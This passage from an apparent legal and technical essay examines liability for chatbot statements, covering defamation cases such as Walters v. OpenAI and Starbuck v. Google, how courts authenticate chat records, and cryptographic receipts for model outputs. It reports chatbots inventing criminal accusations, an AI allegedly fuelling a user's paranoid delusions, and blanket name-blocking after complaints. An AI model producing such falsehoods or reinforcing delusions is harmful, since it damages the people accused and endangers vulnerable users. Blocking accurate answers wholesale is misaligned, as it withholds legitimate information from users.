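The judges rejected the claim that the developer was bound by the offer. An AI system has no legal personality, so it could not make a binding promise itself. The developer had not used the chatbot to communicate offers on its behalf, and the judges thought an ordinary person could not reasonably rely on such a promise. On the separate question of the false information, they treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove the developer was at fault. The developer had warned users about errors and taken the usual technical steps to reduce them, and Liang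 had not shown any real loss. Both parts of the ruling would have been the same even with conclusive proof of what the chatbot had written.

Moffatt had a better reason than Liang to rely on a chatbot, because Air Canada had installed it to answer questions about its own fares. But even Moffatt won on the ground that the airline had been careless, not that it had broken a promise. A customer would have a stronger contract claim if a shop's chatbot quoted a plausible price and took payment. All three chatbots could word their answers just as definitely, but each company would have given its chatbot a different job.

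Courts can apply another test when a chatbot describes its deployer's own services. In May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm relied on unfair-competition law in a ruling on a clinic's chatbot. Vetrugno notes that the court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so this case could produce the first decision on chatbot outputs from Germany's highest civil court. The test under unfair-competition law is whether a business's statement is likely to mislead consumers into a decision they would not otherwise have made. It doesn't require that a customer accepted an offer or that anyone's reputation suffered. A clinic would find it hard to argue that a chatbot it had installed to inform patients was not part of its marketing. The company that trained the underlying model is further removed, because the services are not its own.

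### Walters v. OpenAI

Winning damages under American defamation law is harder than winning an order to stop under German law. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit a gun-rights group had filed against Washington State's attorney general. The chatbot first replied that it could not open his link, but when he tried again it produced a summary in which the group accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl doubted the summary, found within about an hour and a half that it was false, and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

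Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial, on several independent grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not read the document, OpenAI's terms and interface warned of errors, and Riehl did not believe the accusation. Walters also failed to show fault. He argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent, but the judge answered that this would amount to liability without fault, and Walters had offered no evidence of what a more careful developer would have done. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, and he could not. Finally, he admitted that the output had not harmed him.

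The judge could rule for OpenAI on each of these grounds without finding that the words belonged to somebody else. The warnings mattered because they affected how one well-informed reader, Riehl, understood the output. He had other material about the lawsuit and knew ChatGPT's limits. In the Munich case, Google's users saw a confident answer at the top of a search page, and the court asked how a casual reader would understand it. The surveys and experiments on disclaimers suggest that many readers are less careful than Riehl. A claimant who could show that an employer or a customer had believed a false accusation and acted on it would have a much better case than Walters.

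The remedies also differ. A German claimant can get an order against a false statement without proving fault or financial loss. Walters sought money for past harm but had suffered none.

### Whether outputs are anyone's speech

Developers can also object to attribution more generally. The person who makes a statement normally chooses the words and means something by them, but nobody at OpenAI chose, read or believed the sentence about Walters. Riehl's request prompted it, chance influenced the wording, and another attempt might have produced an accurate summary. If every output were OpenAI's statement, the company could assert something to one user and deny it to another at almost the same time. On this view, a model is more like a tool than a spokesman, and when a tool causes harm, courts should ask whether its maker took reasonable care, a question they would skip by treating the output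 as the company's speech.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders take the other side in their essay *AI and Liability* (June 2026). A good reply to the objection is that a letter sent to a customer by a bank's computer is still the bank's letter, even if no employee has read it. The bank decided to use the system, benefits from it and can correct it, while the customer can do none of these things. The Munich court reasoned similarly when it held that only Google could influence its algorithms.

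The analogy is imperfect because a bank's letter follows rules that people at the bank wrote, whereas developers cannot predict each sentence a language model will produce. But that difference bears more on whether the developer was at fault than on whether the output counts as its statement. A court can treat an output as OpenAI's and still require the victim to prove that OpenAI was careless, which is how American law treats a newspaper's false story about a private person. In *Walters*, the judge could rule for OpenAI on fault without having to find that ChatGPT's words were no one's statement.

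AI companies sometimes argue that their models' outputs are speech. When the mother of a dead teenager sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, the company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' outputs. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to treat the outputs as protected speech. A company that wants this protection will find it awkward to argue in another case that its model's outputs express nothing.

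### Liability after notice

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued that a developer could be liable if it let its model keep producing a particular falsehood after learning about it. Once the victim tells the company exactly what the model is producing and why it is false, people at the company know about the problem. If they take no reasonable steps to stop it and the model repeats the claim, the company may have knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood, which is what a public figure must prove in an American libel case. A court would examine the state of mind of the company's staff, so it wouldn't have to decide whether software can know anything.

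Volokh also thought that private individuals might sue over careless design if they could prove a loss. For example, a developer might be negligent if it failed to check whether the quotations in an output existed. He did not think a general disclaimer should defeat a claim, since a newspaper could not avoid liability by warning that some of its stories might be wrong. The Georgia court later gave warnings more weight, but it also relied on the facts that Riehl had not believed the output and Walters had suffered no damage.

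The German cases would look similar under Volokh's approach, since the publishers and the doctor had complained and the false claims were specific enough to check. His approach is more lenient towards developers before a complaint, while the Munich court left open whether they are liable in that period. After a complaint, claimants must prove more under his approach, because a complaint alone does not prove that the company knew a claim was false. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, for instance, relies partly on earlier complaints that he says the company failed to resolve.

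Relying on notice has weaknesses. People cannot complain about accusations they never see in other users' private chats, and a victim may lose a job before the first complaint reaches the company. Models also rephrase their answers, so a filter that blocks one sentence may miss the same accusation in different words. And some complaints are false, because people who have committed fraud also want the accusations removed.

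A binding record would help with some of this. If the person who received the output had a signed receipt, the victim could attach it to the complaint. The company would then know exactly which words to check, and it could not dismiss the accusation as a faked screenshot or plead, as Google did in Munich, that it didn't know whether the text had appeared. But the victim would still depend on the recipient to come forward.

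### The risk of over-blocking

If developers are liable for every false sentence about a person, their easiest precaution may be to stop their models from discussing people at all. The public would then lose accurate information along with the falsehoods. This fear is reasonable, because a developer gains little from any one correct answer but could lose a lawsuit over a wrong one.

In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to print certain names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica linked several of the names to earlier complaints. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose the crime. Turley, an American law professor, had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT had invented, citing a newspaper article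 that did not exist. The block stopped such falsehoods, but it also prevented ChatGPT from giving correct information about the two men or anyone who shared their names. One of OpenAI's internal tools had blocked another name, David Mayer, by mistake, and the company removed that block.

The episode shows that developers can respond crudely to complaints, but no court had imposed strict attribution on OpenAI, and Hood never took his case to judgment. If anything, the blocks show a risk in Volokh's approach, because they followed complaints about particular people, and a company that becomes liable once it is notified has a reason to block before investigating. The law could reduce this incentive by requiring only reasonable steps after a complaint, such as comparing the claim with its sources.

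Google's withdrawal of its Gemma model is weaker evidence. In October 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had produced a false story about a sexual assault accusation against her. Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, saying that Gemma was meant for developers and not for answering factual questions. Developers could still download it or use it through Google's programming interface. The public lost easy access to a small model that was bad at answering factual questions, but could still use Google's other chatbots. Google also acted under pressure from a senator, not under a court order, so its decision is little evidence of how companies would react to strict liability.

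The Munich case is an example of a better response. After the publishers complained, overviews for the same search included a warning not to confuse them with the dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. This was more useful than either the false accusation or no answer. Google argued at the hearing that liability could make AI search impossible, but the court noted that it had offered no evidence. Still, one corrected overview can't show what companies would do if they faced thousands of such orders, particularly with fines of up to €250,000 each time a model repeated a claim they can't reliably block. A developer in that position might well stop answering queries about some names.

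## Who holds the evidence of what a model said

The claimants in Munich, Hangzhou and Georgia could all show a court the words they objected to, because they or the person who received the output had kept a copy. Someone who hears second-hand that a chatbot has accused them of a crime would find this harder, because the only copies may be in a stranger's account and on the developer's servers, and the developer has little reason to look for them.

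### Screenshots, exports, share links and logs

Most complainants start with a screenshot, which is easy to fake. Even a genuine one can mislead, since it shows only what fitted on the screen. A screenshot of a chatbot calling somebody a thief looks the same whether the user asked a neutral question or, ten messages earlier, asked for a crime story. A screenshot is stronger evidence if the person who took it will testify about it, or if other copies from the time match it, as the publishers' emails did in Munich.

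An export contains the whole conversation. ChatGPT's users, for example, can request a file of their past chats, with the time of each message. OpenAI doesn't sign the file, so a user can open it in a text editor and change "30 days" to "90 days". Chats that the user deleted earlier are missing, and a reader can't tell that they existed. Only an account holder can request an export, so it isn't available to someone the model accused in another user's chat, or to most customers who use a chatbot on a shop's or an airline's website.

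A share link is harder to fake than a screenshot. When the user presses a button, the developer publishes a copy of the conversation on its own website, so anyone who opens the link can see that the text comes from the developer's server. But the user can delete the link, and the developer can take the page down or change it. Once the page is gone, a printout of it is no better than a screenshot, unless an independent web archive saved a copy. The page may also omit things that shaped the answer. For example, ChatGPT's shared pages leave out the user's custom instructions, which apply to every chat.

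The provider log, where the developer stores requests and outputs, is usually the most complete record. It can include things the user never saw, such as the system prompt and the model version. A complainant has less control over it than over any other record. The developer could alter the log, but staff who did so during a lawsuit would risk prosecution. A large company is more likely to delete some of the log on schedule, fail to find something or hand over only part of it than to alter it.

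The news organisations and authors suing OpenAI over copyright needed a court order to get a full sample of ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million anonymised logs, but then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the claimants' works. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order for the entire sample, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Two months later a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop its models reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the order for the 20 million logs excluded temporary and deleted chats. Anonymised logs would also be of limited use in a defamation case, because the claimant has to show that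 somebody else received the statement.

Even a well-run log leaves outsiders dependent on the company. When a court order required OpenAI to preserve chats, the company told users that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data. This restriction protects users, but a complainant who asks what the logs contain must accept the company's answer or persuade a judge to intervene.

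Judges also decide whether the public sees the logs. The transcripts in *Raine* are under seal, but a federal judge has since refused to fully seal the ChatGPT conversations of the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The judge allowed only narrow redactions, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

### How courts authenticate electronic records

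American courts require much less than mathematical proof that a record is authentic. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a record must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. Often a witness provides this by testifying, "I typed this question, and this is a picture of the answer." Details that a forger would be unlikely to know can also help. The other side can still argue that the picture is fake, but the mere possibility of editing normally affects how much weight the jury gives the record, not whether the jury sees it.

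Since 2017, parties have been able to replace some live witnesses with written certificates. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or a file. For copied data, an expert typically compares the copy's hash with the original's. A match doesn't show that the original was genuine, because the hashes will still match if a user edits an export and an expert then copies it perfectly.

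A signed receipt would therefore seldom decide whether a court admits a record. It would matter more when the developer contests the record and the jury has to choose between the user's screenshot and the company's log. The federal judiciary's rules committee has considered a draft Rule 901(c) that would make such disputes harder to start. A party that called a record an AI fabrication would first have to offer some evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the record was more likely than not genuine. In 2025 the committee decided to hold the draft in reserve.

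It did publish a different proposal, Rule 707, in August 2025, which addresses whether a machine's output is reliable, not whether it is authentic. If a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, and the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony, the output would have to meet the reliability standards for experts. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The comment period ended on 16 February 2026. The rule could not take effect before December 2027, because the Supreme Court would have to adopt it and Congress would then have time to block it.

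Whether Rule 707 applied to a chatbot's output would depend on why a party offered it as evidence. A claimant who submits a chatbot's false accusation only to prove that the chatbot generated it isn't relying on the accusation being accurate, while one who submits the chatbot's description of its own design to prove how it was designed is relying heavily on that description being accurate. A current case in Delaware involves outputs of both kinds, though Delaware courts have their own rules of evidence.

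### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google for defamation in October 2025. In his complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, he listed 22 outputs from Google's AI products, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025 (Starbuck, 2025). According to these outputs, Starbuck had been accused of raping a minor, had been convicted of violating a restraining order, and had shot a man in the leg over a parking space. Many of the outputs cited news articles that did not exist. Google has not argued that any of the accusations are true.

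Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that the company accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to make them "hallucinate", and objected that he had not named anyone who was misled. Starbuck's lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming".

On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams of Delaware's Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), which means only that the case may proceed. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the complaint's factual allegations, draw reasonable inferences in the claimant's favour and ask only whether success is possible. Federal courts require more than a possibility. Judge Adams wrote that she intended "no agreement with the truth of the matters asserted in the Complaint". Google also assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that an AI output can be defamatory, so she did not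 have to decide whether the law should attribute the 22 outputs to the company.

Google mainly objected that Starbuck had not alleged who received the outputs or in what circumstances. A statement isn't defamation if it reaches only its subject. Starbuck answered that his children and colleagues had received falsehoods about him, and described two strangers who had approached him. One was a woman whose mothers' group had looked him up, and the other believed he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He also relied on an output from Google's chatbot, Gemini, according to which the chatbot had delivered false information about him to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users".

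Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a chatbot's figure of 2.8 million people, though by his own account the chatbot kept inventing things about him. The judge replied that rejecting the figure would mean drawing an inference in Google's favour. She thought it at least possible that the system tracked its users, had counted them correctly and had produced the figure without manipulation. She then inferred that some of those people had received the outputs in the complaint.

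This was a fair application of a lenient rule, but the number is very weak evidence. A language model can generate an exact-looking figure without access to usage records, and the complaint doesn't include the prompt that produced this one. In the complaint, Starbuck also says that Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, falsely stated in 2023 that Google had acknowledged its mistake and apologised to him. That is a good reason to want independent support for a count of Google's users generated by Bard's successor.

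Google also argued that its warnings would have stopped a reasonable reader from believing the outputs. The complaint did not mention warnings, and the judge would not accept Google's description of them without evidence. She could not tell how the warnings were worded, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, the court had evidence of the warnings that the recipient saw.

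Like Walters, Starbuck is a public figure, so he must also prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. He cited another Gemini output, which described the errors as "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagreed with politically. Google asked the judge to infer that manipulative prompts had produced it. She called the theory "sensational" but would not rule out, before discovery, that an AI system could examine its own programming and report accurately on it. She left open whether the output would still support Starbuck's case once the circumstances behind it were known.

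That output is no better as evidence than the user count. A company's admission normally comes from someone who knows the facts and can speak for the company. A chatbot describing its own design does not obviously meet either condition. Starbuck's better evidence is that his lawyers complained to Google by letter on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. But neither side gave the court the letters, so the judge did not know which falsehoods they had identified. Both sides could withhold this evidence, and a record of the chatbot's outputs would not have shown what the letters said.

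The parties' disagreements depend on different kinds of evidence:

| Disputed point | Signed receipt | Full provider log |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did Google's systems produce the 22 outputs? | Yes, if the user kept it | Yes, if Google kept the entries |
| What had the user typed? | Yes, if it covers the whole conversation | Yes |
| Who else received the falsehoods? | Only recipients who come forward | Possibly, through account records |
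| Did 2,843,917 people receive them? | Proves only that Gemini produced the number | Could support an estimate |
| Which warnings did they see? | Only if it records the screen | Only with records of the interface |
| Did Google engineer a bias? | No | No, though it may show patterns |
| What did Google know from the letters? | No | No |

The first dispute, about authenticity, has hardly come up, because Google accuses Starbuck of provoking the outputs, not of forging them. Receipts would have helped most with the second dispute, about whether he provoked them. Starbuck's complaint gives dates and long quotations but few of the prompts. Receipts for entire conversations would show whether someone asked "Who is Robby Starbuck?" or pushed the chatbot towards an accusation, but receipts for only the final message and answer might not. Starbuck could also have filed the full conversations without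 signatures, at least for the chats he conducted himself.

Only a log could show how far the falsehoods spread, and somebody would still have to search it for Starbuck's name, decide which answers were false and allow for deleted chats. The log would identify accounts, but people would still have to testify about what they had read. Starbuck can presumably name his children and colleagues. The two strangers may be harder to find, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that this was "probably our problem" at a later stage.

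Google may have no record of some of the chats. Most of the August outputs in the complaint came from Gemma, which people can also download and run on their own computers. If someone ran it that way, Google would have no log of the conversation, and its servers could not have signed a receipt. The opinion refers to all the products together as "Google AI", so it doesn't cover how anyone was running Gemma.

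### When the company has the only complete copy

Starbuck knew roughly what the chatbots had produced about him. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, says it doesn't know what ChatGPT told her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, before he killed her and then himself in August 2025. In December, First County Bank, as her executor, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in San Francisco, alleging that the chatbot had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother, Fortune (2025) reported.

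The estate's complaint draws on some of the conversations, which Soelberg had posted on social media. In it, the estate accuses OpenAI of withholding the complete history and says the company cited a separate confidentiality agreement as its reason, according to Dataconomy (2025). OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by calling the situation heartbreaking and saying it would review the filings.

OpenAI has a serious privacy argument, since Soelberg was the user and his mother was not. But the missing chats could help either side, because they might contain more encouragement of his delusions or repeated advice to seek help, like the advice OpenAI cited in *Raine*. While only OpenAI can read them, it can choose which parts of the history to rely on. A judge could reduce this advantage by letting both sides' lawyers read the chats in confidence.

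The rulings reported so far are about where the cases will be heard, not about the chats. In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists First County Bank's case among the related suits. Soelberg's own estate is suing OpenAI separately in federal court. On 13 April (Daily Journal, 2026), Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case because he doubted that a ruling on the mother's death would settle the claims about her son's suicide (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

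Signed receipts would have done little for the mother's estate, because they would have gone to Soelberg and whoever controls his devices would now have them. The estate also needs to know whether the posted conversations are representative, and a few genuine receipts can't show what was left out.

A company may say that it doesn't have the record at all, as Tesla did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The record that Angulo and Benavides Leon's family wanted was the data the car had collected just before the impact.

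The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the claimants had recovered the crash data from a copy of the car's Autopilot computer, along with traces showing that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers soon after the crash. Tesla then found the data on its own systems. It denied having hidden anything and attributed the episode to clumsiness. That month, a federal jury in Miami found the company partly responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

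The claimants got the data because they had the car's computer, which Tesla did not control. Users of a hosted chatbot have no such computer to examine. A signed receipt would partly replace it, because a developer that claimed to have no record of a conversation would have to explain its signature on the receipt. However, the crash data showed what the car's sensors had detected, whereas an ordinary receipt would leave out the system prompt and other hidden inputs.

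### Discovery and sanctions as an alternative

Some people think the courts can already deal with this. Discovery can reach the staff emails, complaints and training decisions that Starbuck would need to prove deliberate bias, none of which appears in a receipt. Judges can also correct a company's selection, as they did in the copyright case. If a party loses electronic records it should have preserved, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it.

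This is persuasive for large lawsuits, but discovery begins only after somebody has sued, and usually only after the case has survived a motion to dismiss. Starbuck's case survived under a rule that requires a claim only to be possible, but a federal claim based on an anonymous rumour, with no copy of the output, might not. The duty to preserve records also generally begins when a company should expect a lawsuit, so a developer that routinely deletes a chat before anyone complains has normally broken no rule.

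Sanctions also depend on someone discovering that evidence is missing. In *Benavides* that took forensic work on the car's computer, more than five years after the crash. The newspapers suing OpenAI had also asked for sanctions, and Bloomberg Law reported in March 2026 that the magistrate judge had postponed a decision. Claimants with millions of dollars at stake can afford to pursue missing evidence for years. Moffatt's claim was worth $812, much less than a forensic expert charges for a day. A user whose dispute goes to arbitration will also often get less discovery than a court would allow.

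Receipts would be most useful in these small disputes and in the period before a lawsuit, when a user needs to show that a particular conversation took place. They would also make discovery easier, since a claimant could ask for the log entry that matches a receipt instead of asking a company to search everything. But they can't replace discovery in disputes about what the company knew or how many other people received the same output.

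Outside evaluators can also check a company's account without a lawsuit. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

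With enough access, an evaluator could investigate a claim of engineered bias like Starbuck's by testing the model on many names and asking staff how they trained it. But Google is not part of either arrangement, and OpenAI's assessors work within a scope agreed with the company. They are also unlikely to look up one person's conversation, and if they did, confidentiality might well prevent them from publishing it.

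## How a developer could sign each output

A developer could issue receipts to people like Moffatt using existing cryptography. It would mainly have to decide what each signed statement covers, who keeps it, and how someone could check it a year or two later. Proposals published since 2023 have answered these questions in increasing detail.

### From a signed response to a full design

Panza made the simplest proposal, that OpenAI sign every response from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. As a second-best solution, he suggested that OpenAI reveal the random seed behind each answer, a number that fixes the software's random draws. Anyone who submitted the same seed and prompt could in principle get the same answer. But Panza acknowledged that OpenAI could patch the model so that it never gave a controversial answer again.

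In May 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab proposed adapting C2PA, a standard that software companies, newsrooms and non-profits had developed for media files. Under C2PA, a picture's file can contain a signed record of who made it, when and how. Text is harder to sign, because a sentence copied from a chat window has no file to hold the record. The lab therefore imagined a download button in ChatGPT that would give the user a signed document, perhaps a PDF, while OpenAI kept a copy of the record.

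The record could include the prompt, the model and the time. It could also show whether a safeguard had replaced the original answer, whether plug-ins had contributed, and whether the exchange was part of a longer conversation. Google and Starbuck disagree about this sort of context. But the lab warned that such details might "reveal too much about what users submitted". It also wanted deployers to add their own signed statements, so that an airline, for example, could record how it had changed a model's answer before showing it to a customer.

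The lab also proposed a shared database called a "hashes common". Each developer would send it the hash and creation date of everything its models produced, and anyone could then look up a text. This would help people who have no receipt, such as someone who finds an accusation pasted into an email. Changing even a comma alters the hash, so the lab acknowledged that the database would depend on approximate matching, which is less certain. A short answer such as "Yes, that is correct" would also match many conversations.

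A fuller design from March 2026 relies on the systems that already let browsers check websites. The developer would publish each model's public key in the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. Certificates would link each model's key to a main key belonging to the developer. The signed statement would contain the model's name, the time, a request number, the token counts and the hashes of the input and the output, but not the texts themselves. The user would keep the texts and decide later whether to reveal them. A judge could then check them against the signed statement with existing software.

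### How AEX works

AEX, which Guan also published in March 2026, specifies the details that the earlier proposals left open. It is an extension for APIs that use JSON, a common text format for structured data. Two programs can write the same JSON request differently, for instance with the fields in another order or with 1.0 in place of 1, and the two versions would have different hashes. AEX therefore converts every request and answer to a standard form before hashing it. It works like this:

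1. The user's software sends an ordinary request and asks for a receipt. It can include a nonce, which is a random number for this request only. It can also mark the receipt as required, in which case a service that cannot sign should return an error and not an unsigned answer.

2. The server computes the request commitment, r:

   r = SHA-256(AEX-REQ-V1 ‖ JCS(BoundRequestInput(R, B, N)))

R is the request, B is a rule about which parts of the request to cover, and N is the nonce. JCS is the conversion to standard form, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a hash function with a 256-bit result. AEX-REQ-V1 is a fixed label that prevents anyone from passing off a hash made for one purpose as a hash made for another.

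3. The server hashes the output. If the answer arrives all at once, one hash is enough. Chatbots usually stream their answers in small pieces, called chunks, so the server hashes each chunk Cᵢ together with its position i, and then links the hashes in a chain:

   Hᵢ = SHA-256(AEX-CHUNK-V1 ‖ i ‖ JCS(Cᵢ))

   chain₀ = SHA-256(AEX-STREAM-V1 ‖ r ‖ e)

   chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Here e is a commitment to the request as trusted software rewrote it. If nobody reports a rewrite, e equals r. The last value in the chain depends on the request, every chunk, and the number and order of the chunks.

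4. The server signs a statement containing the request commitment, the output commitment, the signer's name and the nonce, and attaches it to the final chunk.

5. Whoever checks the receipt recomputes both commitments from the saved request and answer. They fetch the signer's public key from a standard address on the signer's website and check the signature. They also have to decide whether they trust the signer.

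The user's software chooses the rule B, which can cover the whole request, all but certain fields, or only certain fields. Guan allows partial coverage because gateways often add harmless data, such as tracking numbers, that would otherwise make a genuine receipt fail. If the rule covers only certain fields, the commitment also records which of them were empty, so nobody between the user and the model can fill one in unnoticed. A judge would need to check the rule, because a receipt that left out the messages wouldn't prove what question the model was answering.

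### One exchange, checked and altered

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot, "Can I claim the bereavement fare after my flight?" The chatbot streams its answer in three chunks: "You can claim it within 90 days," then "but only if you apply" and finally "before you travel." Nobody has rewritten the request, so e equals r and the server computes:

chain₀ = SHA-256(AEX-STREAM-V1 ‖ r ‖ r)

chain₁ = SHA-256(chain₀ ‖ H₁)

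chain₂ = SHA-256(chain₁ ‖ H₂)

chain₃ = SHA-256(chain₂ ‖ H₃)

It signs a statement that includes r, chain₃ and the number of chunks, 3. If the traveller saves everything and a journalist repeats the calculation, the journalist gets the same r and chain₃, and the signature is valid.

Suppose somebody changes "90" to "30" in the saved answer. H₁ changes, and so do chain₁, chain₂ and chain₃. The signature is still valid for the original chain₃, but the journalist's recalculated value no longer matches it, so the checking software reports tampering. To avoid this, the forger would have to defeat the hash function or steal the developer's private key. Changing the question to "before my flight" would also be detected, because r would no longer match.

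A forger has more reason to cut off the end, because without the last two chunks the answer reads as an outright promise of a refund. But the signed statement is attached to the third chunk, so cutting that chunk removes the statement too, and the software reports that the answer is incomplete. If the forger moves the statement to the first chunk, the check fails because the journalist calculates chain₁ and the statement contains chain₃. AEX also lets a server sign checkpoints partway through an answer. With a checkpoint after the second chunk, a traveller whose connection dropped could still prove what the first two chunks contained, and everyone would know that the rest was missing.

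This works only if the traveller saves the original JSON. Text copied from the screen lacks the formatting and identifiers that went into the hashes, so a chat app would need something like the Harvard lab's download button.

If the traveller was using an airline's website, the airline's software called the developer's API, so the airline gets the receipt and the traveller gets it only if the airline passes it on. The airline may also have added a system prompt to the question or removed part of the answer. AEX covers such changes with further receipts, in which each trusted intermediary signs a statement that it turned one request, or one complete output, into another. These receipts could show that the airline had altered the developer's answer, but not whether the alteration was reasonable, and the traveller might never see the original. They also depend on the airline agreeing to sign.

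### Test results and limits

Guan built a prototype and ran five kinds of exchange 20 times each. All 100 receipts passed their checks. Checking took a median of about half a millisecond for a simple answer and up to 1.5 milliseconds for a streamed answer that an intermediary had altered. Complete streamed exchanges took about 243 milliseconds, but 240 of those were pauses Guan added to make the stream easier to observe.

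These results suggest that signing would add very little to the several seconds a chatbot often takes to answer. But the test ran on one computer, with a simulator in place of a language model, so the results are weak evidence of how a large service would cope with millions of users.

As Guan warns, a receipt does not show whether the output is true or which hidden prompts, private documents and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) were used to produce it. A dishonest signer can also sign anything. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a simpler kind of signature and presents the same weakness more favourably. A company that signs a false model name still produces a valid signature, but the customer holds lasting evidence of the lie. If a former employee or a later test exposed the substitution, the company could not deny having named the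 model.

### What signing everything would cost

ChatGPT probably has more traffic than any other chatbot, so its daily message count is a reasonable upper estimate of how many outputs a developer would have to sign each day. A United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives 2.5 billion messages a day and more than 700 million weekly users for mid-2025. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion active users in 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), which would mean about 4.3 billion messages a day if messages grew in proportion. The true figure may be higher, because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it, so five billion is a convenient round number.

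AEX uses the Ed25519 signature scheme, which produces 64-byte signatures. Five billion signatures a day would take up 320 gigabytes, or about 117 terabytes a year. At an assumed storage price of $25 per terabyte per month, keeping a year's worth would cost about $35,000 annually. A full receipt also contains hashes, names and times. If each receipt were 1,000 bytes, a year's worth would take up about 1,800 terabytes and cost roughly $550,000 a year to keep, or 30 cents per million answers. The developer could avoid this cost by leaving storage to users.

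The computing would also be cheap. Five billion signatures a day is about 58,000 a second on average, and one ordinary processor core can make tens of thousands of Ed25519 signatures a second. A company would need extra capacity for busy periods and because the secure devices that hold its keys sign more slowly. Engineers would probably cost more than the machines, because they would have to change every app, keep the signing service running and answer users whose receipts failed.

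### Signatures that already exist

Some smaller services already sign individual answers. They run on trusted hardware, meaning processors that let outsiders verify what code is running. NanoGPT, which sells access to many companies' models, documents receipts from a gateway called RedPill. Each receipt contains hashes of the request RedPill received and the answer it returned, along with the name of the service that ran the model.

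Most of NanoGPT's advice is about when receipts fail. In its tests, receipts were gone from RedPill's servers within a day, so users have to download them immediately. If a stream breaks off, the user usually gets no receipt. NanoGPT normally rebuilds answers that arrive in one piece, which changes the bytes so that they no longer match the receipt. Users who want a verifiable answer must ask for the untouched version and give up features such as web search. The receipt covers the request as NanoGPT forwarded it, not as the user wrote it. On 19 November 2026, NanoGPT listed eight model options as paused while it waited for independent verification of the hardware.

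The company that signs an output may also have no connection with the company that trained the model. RedPill's catalogue includes gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for others to run. A RedPill receipt for one of the model's answers binds RedPill, but OpenAI could truthfully say it had not signed the answer.

Phala offers similar receipts, but ordinary software ignores them, and checking one fully requires a special program. Phala also warns that a receipt's entry about the service behind the gateway is only the gateway's own claim until someone examines the evidence for it. An older version of Phala's signature covers only the hashes of the request and the response. NEAR AI, another such service, keeps its signatures available at any time after a chat, according to a guide on Playbooks' *near-ai-cloud* page. That would suit a complainant much better than RedPill's one-day limit.

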